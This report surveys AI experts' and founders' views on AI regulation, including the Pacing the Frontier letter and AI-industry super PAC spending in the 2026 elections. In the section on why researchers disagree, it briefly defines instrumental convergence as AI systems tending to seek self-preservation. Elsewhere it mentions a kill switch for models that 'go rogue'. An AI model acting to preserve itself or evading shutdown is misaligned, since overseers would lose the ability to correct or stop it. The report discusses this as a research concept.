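Between August and October 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They selected the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% were more worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as were about six in ten members of the public. Another 21% of the experts were unsure, so fewer than a quarter were mainly worried about excessive regulation.

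Nearly half of the AI experts (47%) were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit from it personally. Ferenstein theorized that founders' optimism makes them dislike regulation, but among AI experts, at least, optimism and a wish for more regulation often go together.

More than half of the experts (53%) had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. At least 9% must therefore have wanted more regulation despite this lack of confidence. The experts trusted companies no more than government, but their views of companies varied by employer. In a companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those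 at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate.

These figures are only loosely relevant to frontier AI safety rules. The question covered all kinds of regulation, including rules on privacy and bias. Some of the conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so many of the experts may never have trained a model. The published results also have no separate category for founders or investors.

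Experts agreed much more when the questions were about particular precautions. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. Of these experts, 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. But the institute chose whom to invite, and it asked what companies should do, not what the law should require.

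### A contrary result about AI that can feel

In a May 2024 survey, AI researchers were much less keen than the American public on immediate regulation of AI systems that could experience the world, for example by feeling pleasure or pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults whether governments should regulate such systems now. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the public averaged 0.81 and the researchers −0.09. The researchers' average was close to zero because they were divided, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing.

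Answers to this question don't show what researchers think about AI regulation in general. Their median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had subjective experiences was 1%, so many of them may have thought there was nothing yet to regulate. They could still favor regulation for other reasons, such as the risk that a model without feelings helps someone build a biological weapon. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that people who did want regulation might have been trying to protect humans, the AI systems, or both.

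About 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, and 68% thought developers should start putting safeguards in place now, but 66% opposed a government ban on building the systems.

### How many researchers fear a catastrophe?

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect AI Impacts' funders, who had also supported campaigns about extinction, influenced the wording. Another difficulty is that respondents had to give a number,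 though they may never have thought about the subject before.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people in 92 countries who had published AI papers. About three quarters worked at universities or research organisations. The survey, conducted in June and July 2024, included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% wrote about existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

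The two results are compatible, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also excludes answers about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and people's loss of control over their lives (1%), which were counted separately. Some answers about malicious use may have concerned weapons or cyberattacks, which California law treats as catastrophic risks. But if most researchers had thought disaster was close, more of them would surely have mentioned it.

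The AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues held views found on both sides of the dispute over SB 1047. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, as Andreessen Horowitz does. But two thirds thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, whereas the bill's opponents had fought hard against liability. Both questions were vague, since the survey did not define "open source" and a person can be morally responsible for something without being legally liable.

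The survey's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. The final analysis included 4,260 people, about 4% of those who received an invitation. The results could be far off if researchers who think AI is an ordinary technology were more or less willing than others to answer a general questionnaire.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

Field's own survey is small but addresses disagreement more directly. He e-mailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below come from about 10 safety researchers, 73 academics and 18 people in industry.

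| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

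Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, and so few people from industry responded that the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. The large gap is between safety researchers and everybody else. So it would be misleading to treat a well-known safety researcher as a spokesman for the field, or to assume that professors are much more alarmed than engineers at companies.

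Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. Some must have held both opinions, which is reasonable if they think the danger is real but exaggerated in the headlines.

Field also asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon but not as fast as possible, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. In industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. The groups may therefore disagree more about speed than about danger, although the industry figure represents only six or seven of 18 people.

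Researchers answered all of these surveys before AI began to do much of the work of developing AI. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% of 475 members of a scientific society for AI thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who believed that had little reason to want laws against a danger from AGI, and some have probably changed their minds since.

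### Researchers and SB 1047

Famous AI researchers also disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, publicly supported the bill in August 2024. They thought the next generation of models could pose severe risks and that the bill required little more than companies had already promised to do.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the image dataset that helped start the machine learning boom, opposed the bill in a Fortune article the same month. She argued that it would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models and discourage the release of open models, which university researchers depend on. She wrote before the late-August amendments, which addressed part of her objection. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill.

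Researchers on both sides had business ties, so the split was not simply between independent scientists and business. LeCun worked for Meta, and Li had recently founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Hinton had founded a small company and sold it to Google in 2013, and Bengio had helped found the start-up Element AI in 2016. Of these three founders, only Li was building a company at the time. Her investors' opposition does not make her argument about universities wrong, and she went on to help lead the working group whose advice shaped SB 53.

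In September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs asked Newsom to sign the bill. Some worked for companies that opposed it, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Hill reports that a few months earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Six of the 13 did not give their names. Silence from a lab's staff is therefore poor evidence that they agree with its management.

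The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, sponsored polls on the bill and cited technology workers' answers as evidence of support within the industry. These workers were a small part of a wider sample, and even in a random sample, a subgroup of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most technology workers are also not AI researchers, so these polls are weak evidence of researchers' opinions.

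### *Pacing the Frontier*

The lab employees' letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had far more signatories. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might need a way to gain time, they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

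The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party making sure that everyone kept to the same rules.

The number of signatories grew from 1,134 at the launch to 1,324 by 2 August, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and Willison. The most senior included:

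- from Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- from OpenAI, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen
- from Google, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment
- from Meta, the chief scientist Shengjia Zhao
- from the start-up Thinking Machines, its chief scientist John Schulman

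Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started his own lab. The list includes so many founders that readers can't treat it simply as a message from researchers to their bosses.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at both companies therefore took little risk by signing, unlike the employees who had supported SB 1047 against their employers' wishes. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, according to a launch-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

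Meta, by contrast, is the clearest recent case of a founder and his own senior researcher taking opposite sides in public. On the day its chief scientist signed the statement, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He also told The New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". However, Zuckerberg was attacking other companies and not the statement itself.

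#### Who signed, and what they agreed on

Anthropic employed 533 of the first signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, includes figures from Andrew Trask, who compared similar counts that evening with the number of staff on LinkedIn. He estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three combined. The share among researchers may be higher, because the staff totals include every kind of job, but the signatories also include people who aren't researchers, such as a recruiter and several salespeople. Nobody surveyed the other 96%, and many of them may have agreed without signing.

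Those who did sign wanted different things. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. One colleague promised to fight any permanent pause. Another, Jason Wolfe, wanted to begin with more openness at home about how labs train and use their models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

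The wording made this coalition possible. As thezvi points out, it separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, uses "pace" instead of "pause", and does not spell out the worst dangers. A person could sign without believing extinction was likely or supporting any particular law. The long list of signatories is good evidence that many people inside the labs are worried about the speed of AI development, but weak evidence that they want licensing, audits or limits on training.

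#### The criticisms

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, but they did not explain how to persuade China to join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the labs "could just stop". That is a fair challenge to Amodei, but most of the signatories do not decide how fast their employers move.

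Other critics accused large companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors, though The Next Web notes that this motive is unproven. The request includes no licence or other barrier to new companies, but the requested tools could later be used that way. The same article contrasts the statement with the letter supporting open-weight models, which many of the same companies had backed days earlier. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government could limit how fast companies use AI to develop new models and still let them publish the finished ones.

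Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, thought the statement much too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it that much. He wanted the signatories to say that society might need to stop AI research before it got out of control. thezvi largely agreed with him about the danger but thought that many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop".

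Scientists outside the labs have backed stronger demands. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Anyone could sign, so the total can't be compared with the number of lab employees.

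### Why researchers and founders might disagree

If researchers do want stricter rules than founders, it might be because they understand the technology better. Field found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to be more worried. He asked, for example, about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. People more familiar with it tended to be less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

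Field suggests that some sceptics may not have come across the arguments for worrying about AI. Alternatively, people who are already worried may read more about safety. Field gave respondents randomly chosen short texts, some of them warnings about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. General technical skill does not seem to make people more worried. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, were somewhat more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the same line of research, yet LeCun thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is practically zero.

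Ownership is a more obvious difference, because a professor may have no stake in any AI company. The Pew results fit this explanation, since experts at companies trusted companies more. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers at firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. But people who trust companies may also be more willing to work for one. Employer also made little difference on a question with a lot of money at stake. Among academics, 47% thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their text or images, compared with 43% of researchers in industry.

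Many people also choose their work because of what they already believe. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to become a safety researcher, which would produce the large gap in Field's table even if the job changed nobody's mind. Beliefs may also affect which company people join. Anthropic advertises its concern about safety, and its employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, although both employers supported it. Beliefs may similarly influence who becomes a founder, as the 2017 survey suggested.

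Party politics probably explains little of any difference between researchers and founders. American academics lean towards the Democrats, as did the founders in the 2017 survey. In the Pew survey of the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more worried about too little AI regulation than too much. If every researcher were a Democrat, founders were 81% Democrats and 19% Republicans, and both groups thought like other members of their parties, 64% of researchers and 62% of founders would be more worried about too little regulation. Most surveys could not detect a gap that small.

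Academics have their own interests, however. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so their researchers rely on models that companies publish. A majority of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. A professor could therefore reasonably support audits of the largest labs and still join start-up founders in opposing a rule that discouraged releasing open-weight models.

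## How much do founders' and investors' views shape policy?

Founders and investors have tried to shape AI rules by funding election campaigns, lobbying, taking government posts, and warning that they will invest elsewhere. Lobbying has the clearest record of success, since California and New York both weakened frontier AI bills after companies objected. Campaign spending drew more attention in 2026, but the largest network opposed to strict rules lost nearly every close race it entered.

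### The rival super PACs

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a $100 million network of super PACs. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that it promised to back friendly candidates in both parties and oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI. Its main goal is a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Other backers include Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The network supports Democrats through its arm Think Big and Republicans through another arm, American Mission.

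Public First appeared a few months later to counter it. Public First wants binding rules for frontier AI labs and opposes federal attempts to block state laws without adequate safeguards to replace them. Anthropic announced a first gift of $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 (WYSU (2026)), and had given $40 million by November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge (2026)) reports that Anthropic prohibited any use of the money on elections, though the gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, but its head, Brad Carson, said they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

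The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, and that Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

Meta funds its own groups, which mainly support state candidates friendly to the industry. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, found $1.9 million of spending by these groups up to 22 June. The true figure may be higher, because campaigns for state office file their accounts with the states, where a tracker can easily miss them.

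### Why the published totals differ

Some totals for Leading the Future cover only the central super PAC, while others cover the whole network. Donors had given the super PAC $50 million by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that it raised another $25 million in the first quarter. Together, these amounts match the total of just over $75 million in a June news report reposted by Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours safety rules. The network itself announced totals of $125 million by the end of 2025 and over $140 million by April, which include affiliated groups and possibly unpaid pledges. Public First announced that it had raised $80 million by the end of June.

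Spending totals also vary, mostly because they cover different groups and dates. The highest are in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million | The two main networks' spending on 40 congressional candidates, to the end of June | CNBC |
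| $50.7 million | The two main networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together | White |

About $170 million of the last figure came from the cryptocurrency industry, so it says little about AI.

Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or campaign against the AI industry, so the side that wanted more regulation seems to have spent more on candidates. The $27.9 million is probably too low, because Leading the Future had spent over $24 million by the end of June, and Stan relays a WIRED estimate that it spent about $10 million more in the general election. Even that total of about $34 million would be less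 than the $44.4 million.

### A few very large donors

Three households gave Leading the Future $75 million. If 1,000 founders had each given $5,000, they would have raised $5 million, a fifth of Horowitz's gift. Campaign money gives the most weight to whoever is richest and cares most about the subject, whereas a survey counts every founder equally. Andreessen and Horowitz both once founded companies, but they are better examples of investors than of founders.

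Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from a small group of AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic. Because the group is small and funded both sides of the argument over AI regulation, its donations don't show what most founders think.

### The Bores race

The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their total for the primaries, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him.

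*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total than Sledge's $21.3 million because it includes $19 million from all the AI groups that supported Bores. Stan attributes about $15 million of this support to Public First. The rest came from groups outside the two main networks, which Sledge doesn't count. Even after accounting for these groups, the totals differ by a million or two.

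Bores came a close second in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you". The outcome is hard to credit to AI money, because Lasher had been the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him.

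The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But the groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as his attackers, which could also explain his rise.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against critics of the industry in 2024. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake succeeded because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, while many were beginning to care intensely about AI. Candidates can therefore use the AI industry's attacks on them to win support.

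Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect trouble if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input. The signal probably weakened after June. A person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else, according to the report that Encode AI reposted.

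### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and lost all three. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

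Whether Public First's candidates won depended mostly on their party. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a House seat in San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. If the group's money or message had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better.

Gage reports that all five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's targets. Both are newer groups that campaign against candidates friendly to the AI industry, and Guardrails Alliance's donors include AI workers and teachers' unions. Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups had ten targets in total. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

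Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future replied that it was planning for several elections and that 2028 would "show who actually cares". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Observers also disagree about how much AI influenced voters. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, interprets the election as support for AI guardrails, though she is a Democratic congresswoman with her own AI bill. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes except in some local contests.

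The polls seem to conflict too. In research that Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Concern may have grown over the summer, but the exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people blame for high electricity bills. Voters could also call several issues major factors, so some who chose AI and data centres might have voted the same way without AI.

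Local ballot measures are clearer evidence of hostility because voters were answering a single question. Voters rejected the industry's position on data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But a person who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion on catastrophic risk.

The industry's political spending also gave its opponents something to campaign against. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements attacking technology companies or promising to hold them to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One of the newer advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, the Republican in the North Carolina race, for having the support of an AI super PAC. The increase is too large to dismiss, although Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and had a reason to stress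 it.

### Why wins in safe seats prove little

By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries held. A super PAC could have a record like this even if its money changed nothing. If it backed 25 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning without its help, an average of 24.5 would win anyway. Even if its money made all of them certain to win, it would add only half a win on average.

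Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Similarly, Sledge calculated shortly before the election that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

Primaries in safe seats can matter more than these figures suggest, because the dominant party's nominee usually wins the general election. In March, Leading the Future backed the winners of three Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, spending at least $500,000 on each (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). But a seat that looks safe can still be lost. The North Carolina winner appears to have been Buckhout, who lost in November.

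Winning a primary also doesn't show that voters agreed with the donors about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that one of the group's advertisements praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. If elected, Gober may still be grateful to the donors, but only his votes in Congress could show whether he is.

### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to persuade sitting officials by explaining how a bill would affect their clients, suggesting new wording and organising letters from companies. Campaign Legal Center argues that companies use lobbying to build on their campaign spending, and compares the AI industry with oil and pharmaceutical companies, which have spent heavily on both for decades.

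The strongest evidence that lobbying changed AI rules is that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became less strict after companies objected. The changes gave companies much of what they wanted, but Governor Hochul may also have wanted New York's law to match California's regardless of their objections. After the changes, Leading the Future supported the New York law but still campaigned against Bores, largely because he had wanted a stricter version.

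Leading the Future probably spent most of its $8 million against Bores after Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and money spent after the signing cannot have caused the changes. Fear of future spending could have influenced legislators earlier, but nobody has shown that it did.

Companies that want safety rules lobby too, as Anthropic did on SB 1047 and SB 53. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not tried to advance such laws. Lobbying by one part of the industry can therefore provoke spending by another, and the two may partly offset each other.

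Cryptocurrency is the most encouraging precedent for AI donors. After Fairshake's spending in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies that usually hold a fixed value against the dollar. But Trump also supported the industry, so the law's passage doesn't clearly show what effect the spending had.

### The threat to move investment

A company can influence a government without paying anyone, because officials worry about losing jobs and tax revenue. This influence is hard to measure, since an official may soften a bill before any company complains. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive AI developers away from California, but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, gave companies little reason to leave because its duties were light.

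The threat works only where people want the investment. The 2026 ballot measures suggest that many communities would rather not have data centres. Hashim reports that, the day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. In this case, voters and officials were threatening the industry's investments.

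### David Sacks and other investors in government

Public office gives investors the most direct influence, because they can help write policy. The chief example is David Sacks, who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and had left that post by September 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Wall Street Journal reported when Leading the Future launched that the group's position would mostly match Sacks's. Vance and Andreessen also had official roles.

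The administration followed Sacks's preferences most closely on state AI laws. In his December 2025 order against these laws, Trump told Sacks and the White House science adviser to propose a federal law to replace them. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. The case for Sacks's influence is stronger here than on the cancellation of Biden's AI order, which Trump had promised before Sacks took office. Many Republicans wanted to keep state AI laws, so party loyalty alone would not have led Trump to oppose them.

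Other decisions went against what Sacks and his allies wanted. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 amounted to a form of regulation by official approval, whereas Sacks made clear in his reply to Amodei that September that he preferred to rely on lawsuits. The controls also gave the government some of the power over leading AI companies that Andreessen had feared under Biden. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

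Policy seems to have followed investors' views when the question was mainly about business, but security concerns seem to have outweighed those views once models looked dangerous. Sacks's departure may also have mattered, but the public record does not show how much.

People close to Sacks are also active in campaigns. Innovation Council Action is another group that wants one national framework for AI, and its directors include executives of his venture firm, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

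### What the money did not stop

Leading the Future chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio for its first operations. Within a year, New York, California and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws. Illinois enacted its law last, and that law was the strictest of the three on outside audits.

Congress has also refused the donors' main request, which was to override state AI laws. Republicans tried several times and failed, even while they controlled both houses and had the president's support. Some Republicans have moved towards stricter rules. In October Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for technology, supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", an idea close to SB 1047's shutdown rule.

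Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He argues that members will fear Leading the Future less after its defeats, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they don't want to upset the new majority. He made this forecast the morning after the election, when he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives, far more than the Democrats have.
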